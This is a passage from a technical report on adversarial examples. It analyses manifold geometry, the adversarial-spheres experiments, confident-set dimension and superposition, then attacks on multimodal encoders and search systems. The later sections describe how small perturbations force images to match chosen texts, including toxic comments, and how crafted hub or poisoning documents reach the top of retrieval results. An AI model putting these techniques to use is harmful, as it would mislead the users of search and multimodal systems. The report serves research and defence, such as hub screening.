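With random signs, the typical change is only about 0.015. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the data density at a point doesn't affect how sensitive the model is there. The directions in which the data vary can still matter, because training may leave some weights unchanged.

Linearity only partly explains adversarial examples in deep networks. If a network were linear over the length of an attack, a single step in the best direction would work as well as many small ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that multi-step attacks work better, which suggests that the network is appreciably nonlinear even over such short distances.

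### Leaving the manifold

The codimension of a data manifold is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that higher codimension gives an attacker more directions that lead off the manifold. If the images of one CIFAR-10 class lie near a surface of about 20 dimensions, roughly 3,050 of the 3,072 directions lead off it. Training constrains the network only weakly in those directions, which offers a mechanism by which low data density could produce adversarial examples. In a related account, the decision boundary tilts toward the data along directions in which the data barely varies.

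Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples on the manifold as well (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2019). Salvatore and colleagues cite this as a counterexample to the idea that models fail only when a change moves the input off the manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so any test for such examples in photographs has to rely on an approximation.

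Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using synthetic data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The data has two classes, each spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million distinct points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more.

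They next searched for errors on the spheres. After each step of the attack, they rescaled the point to its original length, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Every point on the inner sphere, including those the network misclassifies, has the same density under the true distribution. Neither low density nor distance from the manifold can therefore explain why the network misclassifies some points and not others. The misclassified points have a tiny total probability only because they cover a tiny part of the sphere.

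Training data was still scarce in the sense that most points on the sphere were far from any training example. About 25 million of the training points were on the inner sphere, but in 500 dimensions a random point there would be about 1.2 from the nearest of them, only slightly less than the typical distance of 1.41 between two points. The errors were thus much closer to ordinary test points than any training example was.

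A simpler network shows how this scarcity can matter. It has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input, and it assigns points inside the ellipsoid to the inner sphere. It is correct everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If one of them is 1.2, the network is wrong where the inner sphere crosses that axis, because the sum there is 1.2. At a random point, however, each $z_i^2$ is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of all 500 values and one bad value hardly affects it.

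When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a continuous supply of new points, all 500 values ended up in the correct range. With only a million training points, well over half the values were out of range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The extra data helped by constraining all 500 directions, even though every point was still far from its neighbours. In this report's terms, it improved training coverage without making any part of the sphere denser relative to the rest.

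The loss function contributed too. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but some values moved out of range, and attacks began to succeed again after 1,000 steps.

In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors on the manifold, but this doesn't prove that none existed. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes whether a nearby failure exists from whether a particular attack can reach it.

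### Why a few errors can be close to everything

In high dimensions, almost every point is near an error, even when the error rate is low. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 when $n = 500$. Suppose a model is wrong wherever the first coordinate exceeds a threshold, and these errors make up 1% of the sphere. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.10. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so moving it by about 0.10 is enough to reach an error.

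Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the same number of errors would be farther away on average. If $\mu$ is the error rate, the greatest possible average distance to an error is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes this distance only 2.6 times as long. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to this limit.

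The limit is much less restrictive for real images, which vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average was 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a classifier about five times as robust at a similar error rate. A second hypothetical set, which cut across a direction in which digits barely vary, contained only 0.01% of the images but was just 0.084 away on average. This fits the off-manifold account, in which errors are both rare and close because they lie along a thin direction.

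### Impossibility results and real images

Some theorems go further and imply that even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable* contains one of the best-known. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it as follows. Let all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that images occupy a cube, and let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere. If the classifier gives that class less than half the cube's volume, an image from the class is either already misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

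$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the data is spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough with 99.3% probability. Such a perturbation is very short, since two random points in the cube are about 158 apart in 150,528 dimensions.

The theorem requires spread-out data, which is nearly the opposite of a thin manifold surrounded by empty space. If the images of a class crowd into a small volume, $U$ becomes very large and the bound falls below zero, which makes it useless. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also cite a result by Pal and others that this crowding is necessary for a robust classifier to exist. It isn't sufficient, because the classes also have to be far enough apart.

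To find out whether real classes are this crowded, the team used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images labelled by the program that made them. For each class, they measured the volume $V$ of a box containing all its images and aligned with their main directions of variation. They computed $\lambda = -\ln V / n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, so $e^{-\lambda}$ is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05, in a cube with sides of length 1.

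At 32 × 32 pixels, the theorem gives a useful bound for the seed images only if a perturbation can change each value by about half the brightness range, which is far more than real attacks need. The volume estimates are rough because each class had too few photographs and the team had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class. But even a large error in the volumes would not make the bound useful for perturbations as small as those in real attacks.

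Real classifiers are still easy to attack. The team trained 16 combinations of network and defence at each of four resolutions, then found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to cause 90% of correctly classified images to be misclassified. The table gives the figures for the most robust combination at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns give the equivalent $\ell_2$ lengths, calculated by multiplying each figure by the number of pixel values in the image and taking the square root.

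| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows. The change per pixel value did shrink, and this is probably closer to what a person would notice, but the total length of the perturbation rose for all three collections. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the mean squared change would be 39 times smaller for a perturbation of fixed length. It fell by factors of only 6 to 22. The boundary was farther away at the higher resolution, although its distance did not grow in proportion to the length of the images themselves.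 Some undefended networks did become easier to fool by both measures. For MobileNet on the AI-generated images, the perturbation length fell from about 0.30 to 0.20.

At 400 × 400 pixels, changing an image's classification to a chosen wrong class took a perturbation only 1.5 to 2 times as long, on average, as changing it to just any wrong class. Even the hardest target class took a small perturbation to reach. An ordinary image evidently lies close to the regions of all the classes, including those it looks nothing like.

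### Sampling confident assignments

Salvatore and colleagues studied those regions directly. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They call this the perceptual manifold, but it needn't be a smooth surface, so "confident set" is a plainer name. They sampled it in four steps:

1. Fill an image with independent random values between 0 and 1.
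2. Change it slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen class fastest.
3. Reset any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They used two measures to estimate the dimension of the resulting samples. The participation ratio uses the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each principal direction:

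$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The first measure equals $k$ if the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. The second, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension, gives only a lower bound because no feasible number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate in this many dimensions.

They also tested CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space. Here the confident set for a caption contains every image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. This threshold is high, since real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption and random noise scores about 0.25.

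| Model and target | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate | Same measures for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 and 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 (participation ratio only) |
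| CLIP, room captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |

The control caption for CLIP was a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimension of its confident set was statistically indistinguishable from that of the real captions, so the dimension doesn't depend on the caption's meaning. The samples for both kinds of caption looked like noise. CLIP's image encoder can therefore place noise images closer to a meaningless caption than it usually places photographs to their own captions.

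Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large must come close to any image, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. They work out the distance for a simplified case, in which the confident set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in a cube with $D$ dimensions. For two random points in the cube, the difference in each coordinate has variance $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$. Each of the $D - d$ directions that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, a random point is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out to about $R$, the root mean square of its semi-axes. The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

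$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2.$$

CIFAR-10 images have $D = 3{,}072$ dimensions. The squared distance from a random image to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid would be about 509, barely less than the 512 between two random images. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and semi-axes between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives about 11 for those semi-axes, perhaps because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

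Even a squared distance of 11 is too far for a typical adversarial example. Squared distances of 11 and 50 are lengths of 3.3 and 7.1, but the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value, allows a length of at most 1.7. High dimension doesn't guarantee closeness either. A ball of radius 0.1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula gives a squared distance of 507 for it. The distance depends on the size $R$ as well as on $d$, and counting dimensions doesn't measure $R$.

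### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that robust networks have lower-dimensional confident sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by how well they withstand attack. The more robust networks did have lower-dimensional sets, though they weren't trained to. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the roughly 10 for natural images. The search also had to move the noise farther to reach lower-dimensional sets, with the squared distance rising from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest.

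The samples began to look like real objects in the few cases where the dimension was lowest. One network classified 71% of test images correctly under attack, and its samples included a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a less robust network, with 43% accuracy under attack, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and all the samples looked like noise. The same relationship between dimension and robustness also appeared in ImageNet networks.

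These correlations could arise because robustness lowers the measured dimension, rather than because a lower dimension makes a network robust. A robust network's output changes slowly, so the search has to alter the noise more before the probability reaches 90%. A longer search replaces more of the independent noise with patterns that the samples have in common, which lowers the measured dimension. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which usually give correctly classified photographs a probability of 60–70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

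### Does the dimension depend on the starting image?

A blogger who repeated the sampling objected that the estimate depends heavily on where the search starts. Starting from images of one uniform colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 instead of thousands, and a two-neighbour estimate of about 13 instead of hundreds. Three numbers specify a uniform colour, so the starting images spanned at most three dimensions, and by the participation ratio the search added almost none.

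The figure of 3,060 seems to have the same explanation. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples per class. In a million images of pure noise with 3,072 independent values, the participation ratio would come out at about

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1 + 3{,}072/10^6} \approx 3{,}063.$$

This is almost exactly the figure reported for the non-robust network. The search barely has to change a noise image before such a network classifies it with high confidence, so the samples keep the dimension of the noise images they started from.

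The paper's appendices don't resolve the objection. In one experiment, the team started from natural photographs of other classes and searched for confident "truck" images. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two correlated strongly across networks, but the team reported no dimensions for these samples. They also sometimes added noise during the search, mostly for the more robust networks, which could have affected the dimension too.

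The blogger also criticised the comparison with human perception. The estimates of 10 to 20 dimensions describe collections of natural photographs, but people can recognise many other images. For example, they can still recognise a cat under faint static, and static can vary in every direction. The blogger raised both estimates to about 250, roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks, by surrounding a recognisable object with strong noise. Strictly, every confident set has full dimension, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

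The distances are more convincing than the dimensions. An ordinary network will confidently assign almost any starting image to the chosen class after a small change. Hein and colleagues had proved that ReLU networks become confident far from the data, but these assignments are nearby and cover all ten classes. Confident answers are everywhere in the space without data, and most are for inputs that have no correct class, whereas the pocket account suggests that errors are rare exceptions scattered among correct answers.

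Low data density may make adversarial examples possible, but it doesn't determine how many a network has. The same regions contain no natural photographs for all 18 networks, yet their accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to above 70%. The networks differed in architecture and training, and some training methods add perturbed or synthetic images. How training shaped each network in those regions matters more than the low density.

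### Fragile features and superposition

Some explanations attribute adversarial examples to what the network learned where data was plentiful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that are highly predictive but imperceptible to people. Its best evidence came from training a network on images that an attack had altered toward the wrong class, using that class as the label. The labels would look incorrect to a person, yet the network learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the classes, so the network's response to them can't be just arbitrary behaviour in a region without data.

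Salvatore and colleagues reply that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the networks' confident sets shrink as a whole. This argument is only as strong as the dimension estimates it relies on. The two accounts are also compatible, since a network could learn fragile patterns from the data and then also respond to them in noise.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different cause: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

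Suppose 400 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature. Activating each by 0.05 takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{400} \times 0.05 = 1$ and changes the target by $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$. A perturbation of the same length along the target feature's own direction would change it by only 1.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was active. When features were active less often, the models packed in more of them, and attacks did more damage, except that vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In these models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

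The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions with different levels of adversarial training. As a proxy for superposition, they measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the network's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately for the more robust versions. They could think of no explanation other than less superposition, but activations that vary mostly in a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

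Scarce data partly explains adversarial examples in this account. Training seldom penalises interference between two features that rarely occur together, so a model can let them overlap. An attack that activates hundreds of features at once creates a combination that the training data probably never contained, so the data density there is extremely low. But the overlap that causes the error is in the weights and is the same at every input, so more examples would help only if they made the network separate the features.

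## Perturbation attacks on image-text and search embeddings

An attack on a classifier aims at one of that classifier's wrong classes, but an attack on an encoder needs no class label at all. The attacker picks a target vector $t$, such as the embedding of some sentence, and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that brings $g(x + \delta)$ close to it. If the two vectors end up a distance $\eta$ apart, and a later step $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ in that neighbourhood, then

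$$\|h(g(x+\delta)) - h(t)\|_2 \le L_h\,\eta.$$

When $\eta$ is small, every program that uses the embedding gives nearly the same result for the altered input as for the target, even a program written after the attack.

### ImageBind and AudioCLIP

Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, both of which are encoders that place images, sounds and text in one space. The first row of the table gives the results for unaltered images and their true labels. The other rows show how often a randomly chosen label was the nearest one to the image, and the label's average cosine similarity to the image.

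| Change allowed per pixel value | ImageBind: label nearest | ImageBind: cosine | AudioCLIP: label nearest | AudioCLIP: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true label) | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| None (random label) | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Both encoders matched attacked images to random labels more reliably than they matched unaltered images to the right ones. The error also affected later steps that used the embeddings. At 16/255, an image generator using ImageBind's embeddings produced the target 64% of the time from attacked images, but the correct subject only 42% of the time from unaltered photographs.

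The attacked embeddings land in a region that contains text embeddings but hardly any embeddings of real photographs. ImageBind's cosines between photographs and their true labels have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the 0.57 reached at 1/255 is more than five standard deviations above their average.

The emptiness of the region where the embedding lands doesn't explain why such a small perturbation moves it there. The attacks started from ImageNet photographs, mostly of common objects and animals, which probably appear often in the web images used to train the encoder. Raising the cosine from 0.09 to 0.57 requires turning the embedding by at least 30 degrees, which moves a unit vector by at least 0.5. The perturbation was at most 1.5 long, so the embedding moved by at least 0.34 per unit of input distance. By comparison, two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are 78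 apart, and their unit-length embeddings can be at most 2 apart, a ratio of at most 0.026. Per unit of input distance, the embedding therefore moves at least 13 times as far under the attack as it does between two such photographs.

The sound experiments bear more directly on training coverage. AudioCLIP was trained on paired sounds and texts, while ImageBind was trained without such pairs and aligned the two only indirectly. At the smallest perturbation limit, attacks on sound classification succeeded 93% of the time against AudioCLIP and 13% against ImageBind, the opposite of what would be expected if missing pairs made the alignment fragile. However, AudioCLIP takes a raw waveform as input and ImageBind takes a spectrogram, so the same limit doesn't allow equivalent perturbations. At ten times that limit, nearly every attack on either encoder succeeded.

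The steep directions seem partly specific to each network. ImageBind's image encoder started from a vision transformer trained as part of CLIP, while AudioCLIP's started from a convolutional network. Images altered to fool a separate CLIP-style vision transformer also fooled ImageBind every time, but fooled AudioCLIP only 1% of the time. We would expect this if training left different directions unconstrained in different networks. However, images altered to fool a transformer and a convolutional network together fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time, so the two designs share some steep directions.

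### Matching any image to any text

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, perturbed ImageNet photographs to match each of the 992 texts in a collection of short toxic comments. ImageBind assigned every perturbed photograph to the chosen comment. The average length of the perturbation was 0.98 for one-token comments and 0.47 for three-token comments.

Those lengths may be too low. The same paper reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of 43 to 47 decibels as its measure of image quality, which for images of this size implies lengths of about 1.7 to 2.7. Either way, the perturbations are about as long as the 1/255 perturbations in the table above but less evenly spread, since the largest change to any single pixel value averaged between 0.03 and 0.09, or roughly 8 to 23 brightness steps.

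Salman and colleagues argue that models with impressive benchmark scores can be easy to mislead because the input and embedding spaces have so many dimensions that "even the largest dataset will cover the spaces very sparsely". This is a sound point about benchmarks, since a score on sampled images is little evidence of how a model handles the points between them. It is weaker as an explanation of the attacks. Every dataset is sparse in 150,528 dimensions, so sparsity alone can't explain why one encoder is more fragile than another. Salman and colleagues themselves suggest a different root cause, which is that nothing in a transformer prevents very different inputs from having the same embedding.

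The altered images were also much more sensitive to Gaussian noise than the originals, a difference that some detectors use. The images that match a chosen text therefore seem to occupy narrow regions of pixel space, even though there was one close to every photograph tested.

### Newer encoders

More recent models that use ordinary encoders are still easy to attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder. Attacks designed to make it produce a chosen caption succeeded almost every time. Replacing the encoder with an adversarially trained version of CLIP partly protected the model against smaller perturbations, but most attacks still succeeded at 8/255. The paper's own training method suppressed the attacks while keeping captions accurate.

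*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) examined FuseLIP, a family of models that convert an image into discrete tokens and then embed image and text together. With the original converter, FuseLIP had no robustness to perturbations of either 2/255 or 4/255, although the conversion might be expected to discard such small changes. Replacing only the converter's encoder with an adversarially trained one improved robustness on every dataset.

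In both studies, the set of natural images stayed the same when the encoder changed. The new encoder differed in how training had shaped it around those images, so the improvement reflects better training coverage rather than higher data density.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), the recent encoder SigLIP2 was the most robust model overall when images contained misleading text or unusual content. Such images differ visibly from ordinary ones, so the result doesn't show how far a change of 1/255 would move SigLIP2's embeddings.

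### When a small shift changes a ranking

In search, the shift needed to change a result has an exact formula. Let $q$ be the query's embedding, and let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of two documents, with $a$ ranked above $b$. If the score is the inner product, the gap between them is $q \cdot (a - b)$. Moving the query by $\delta$ changes the gap by $\delta \cdot (a - b)$, which is most negative when $\delta$ points from $a$ towards $b$. The shortest shift that closes the gap therefore has length

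$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{q \cdot a - q \cdot b}{\|a - b\|_2}.$$

This is the safe radius $m/L$ again, where the margin $m$ is the score gap and the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the distance between the two document embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, that distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. The table compares a crowded region, where several documents match the query well, with a sparse one.

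| Region | Scores | Gap | Cosine between documents | Distance between documents | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.82 and 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Sparse | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.16 |

Crowding narrows the gap, but it also brings the documents closer together, which makes the gap respond more slowly to a shift. In this example, the gap is 10 times smaller and the distance between documents is only 2.8 times smaller, so a shift about 3.5 times shorter changes the crowded ranking.

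Neither the gap nor the distance depends on how steep the encoder is, so crowding can make rankings fragile even where the encoder is well trained, because so many documents are almost tied. A change in ranking may do little harm, since two documents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 probably cover much the same material. It does more harm if the documents contradict each other or if someone planted one of them.

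An attacker is more likely to control a document than a user's query. Rotating the lower-scoring document's embedding towards the query until both documents score equally takes a shift of about 0.034 in the crowded case and 0.22 in the sparse case. Crowding therefore matters even more for attacks on documents than for attacks on queries.

Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, model how crowding can hide the right document without any perturbation. Suppose the correct document lies at distance $\epsilon$ from the query, and other documents are scattered at random with density $\lambda$. The correct one ranks first only if no other document falls inside the ball of radius $\epsilon$, which has volume $V(\epsilon)$, and the probability of that is

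$$P \approx e^{-\lambda V(\epsilon)}.$$

The search succeeds 90% of the time if we expect 0.1 other documents in the ball, and 37% of the time at ten times that density. In ten dimensions, a perturbation that pushes the query 10% farther from the correct document multiplies the ball's volume by 2.6, so success falls from 90% to 77% at the lower density and from 37% to 7% at the higher one. These figures hold if documents are scattered independently. Ashrafi and Roth argue that real collections are more clustered and that the search would fail sooner in them.

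### Hubs

In search, a hub is a document that appears in the top $k$ results for unusually many queries. With 10,000 queries, 1,000 documents and $k = 10$, the average document appears 100 times, so one that appears 2,000 times is a hub.

Some hubs arise naturally, but crafted ones can be the top result for far more queries. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), the most common natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 text queries, while a single altered image was the top result for more than 21,000.

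One vector can match many queries if it points along their average. The average score of a document $x$ over all queries is $x \cdot \bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average query. If document and query vectors have length 1, this score is largest when $x$ points along $\bar q$, and the maximum is the length of $\bar q$. For many queries with an average cosine of $c$ between them, that length is approximately $\sqrt{c}$. Even if $c$ is only 0.1, a vector along the average scores about 0.32 with a typical query, which is more than the 0.29 that ImageBind gives a photograph and its own label. A crafted image can therefore score higher than genuine matches in a space where those matches are weak.

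In text search, relevant documents score higher, and anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions, becomes important. Suppose again that each embedding is a shared vector plus an individual part at right angles to it. The shared vector has length $\sqrt{c}$, so two unrelated embeddings have cosine $c$. If the individual parts of a query and a document have cosine $r$, the document's score is $c + (1 - c)r$. A hub that points along the shared vector scores $\sqrt{c}$ with every query, and it beats the document when

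$$r < \frac{\sqrt{c}}{1 + \sqrt{c}}.$$

The hub outranks documents with $r$ below 0.24 when $c = 0.1$, and below 0.47 when $c = 0.8$. Anisotropy therefore makes hubs more powerful in this model, but a document with $r$ above 0.5 always outranks the hub. Queries with no close match in the collection are most at risk. Sparsity of stored documents thus makes hub attacks easier, whereas crowding makes near-ties easy to reverse.

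### Geometry and attacks on search

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured how easily a few crafted passages could reach the top results of nine text encoders used for search. In one test they added ten passages about an invented phone brand to a collection of 8 million. Ordinary advertising text never reached the top ten results, but passages optimised for the encoder E5 did for 76% of phone-related queries not used in the optimisation. These passages contain long stretches of added text, so the experiment shows how many queries a single well-placed vector can rank highly for, not how strongly the encoder responds to small changes.

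The encoders varied widely in susceptibility, and Ben-Tov and Sharif identified several properties associated with it. Encoders that rank by inner product were more vulnerable than those that rank by cosine. Inner products grow with vector length, and the crafted passages had unusually long vectors. Among the cosine encoders, those with higher average similarity between random texts tended to be more vulnerable. E5, which is strongly anisotropic, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, which is not. Attacks were also harder when the targeted queries were more varied, as the formula for the average query suggests, because varied queries have a lower $c$.

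A model with a low average cosine can still be vulnerable. In a separate test with MiniLM, ten crafted passages inserted into the Harry Potter books reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif present their geometric findings as correlations and leave the causes to future work.

They also suggest that encoders may be more vulnerable to attacks on queries unlike those in their training data. Their example is Contriever, which hadn't been trained on MS MARCO, the collection of web searches used in the tests. It was vulnerable even to passages that only repeated likely queries. This is the closest their study comes to testing the effect of training coverage, but Contriever also ranks by inner product, which could account for much of its weakness.

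### Search encoders built from language models

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on six search encoders built from large language models and two older encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3. They added 50 crafted documents to each of three collections and counted the queries that returned at least one of these documents in the top 20.

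| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer encoders generally did better, but some of the low figures may be due to a weak attack. The team used a version of the older HotFlip method, and Ben-Tov and Sharif had found that basic HotFlip attacks understate how vulnerable search encoders are. For every pair of encoders, documents crafted for one succeeded against the other less than 1% of the time. This again suggests that the weak spots differ between networks.

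The team then looked for geometric properties that predicted robustness. They left out Contriever because inner-product ranking would have distorted the comparison. Across the remaining seven encoders, the average cosine similarity between random documents was the best predictor. On MS MARCO, its correlation with the loss of search quality was 0.91 for misspelled queries, 0.92 for reordered words and 0.97 for synonyms. Its correlation with the success of crafted documents was also 0.91.

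Seven encoders is a small sample, and the last correlation mainly reflects the difference between four encoders with success rates below 1% and three with rates between 6% and 10%. Across the three collections, at least seven of the 18 correlations with average cosine were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be pure noise, although the tests aren't independent because they all use the same encoders.

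Two other measures did worse, and neither was consistently related to robustness. The first was how evenly the embeddings used the available dimensions. The second was the average spectral norm of the weight matrices, a rough stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm result is not very surprising, because layer-by-layer norms are a poor guide to how sharply the whole network's output changes near a particular query.

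To test whether anisotropy causes fragility, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 encoder with a penalty on the similarity between documents. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and search quality stayed the same, but the encoder did not become more robust to misspellings, synonyms or other changes to the query.

The shared-vector model may explain this. The shared part cancels when we subtract one document from another, so the shift needed to swap two documents in the ranking is proportional to the length of their individual parts, $\sqrt{1 - c}$. Lowering $c$ from 0.801 to 0.139 roughly doubles both that length and the safe radius. But a misspelling that turns the query's individual part by a given angle also moves the embedding about twice as far, so the ranking changes just as often. If this is right, the average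 cosine predicts robustness across encoders because it correlates with something else, such as better training.

The same argument doesn't apply to hubs, because their advantage depends directly on $c$. The published test of the retrained encoder covered only changes to queries, so lower anisotropy might still protect against crafted documents.

Training coverage may explain part of the difference between encoders. On MS MARCO, misspelling one word of the query lowered Contriever's search quality by about 42%, but lowered that of Qwen3, Linq and GTE by only 6% to 12%. Large language models learn from web text full of typing errors, so their training covers misspelled words better. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because ReasonEmbed also builds on a Qwen3 model and its search quality fell by about 27%. Either its later training on reasoning tasks undid some of the benefit, or the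 other encoders' later training added to it. Synonyms are harder to learn from noisy spelling, and substituting them lowered every encoder's search quality by 22% to 27%.

### Screening out hubs

Since a hub has to appear in the results of many queries, a search system can look for one before adding a document to its collection. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test each new document $x$ against $M$ sample queries $q_1, \dots, q_M$. For each query, $\tau_j$ is the score of the document currently in tenth place. The hub score is the fraction of sample queries for which the new document would enter the top ten:

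$$h(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[x \cdot q_j > \tau_j\right].$$

They used 5,571 sample queries and a collection of 100,000 financial, medical and scientific documents. They set the limit on $h$ at 0.0007, or about four of the sample queries, so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. A limit this low shows that a typical document is retrieved for few queries.

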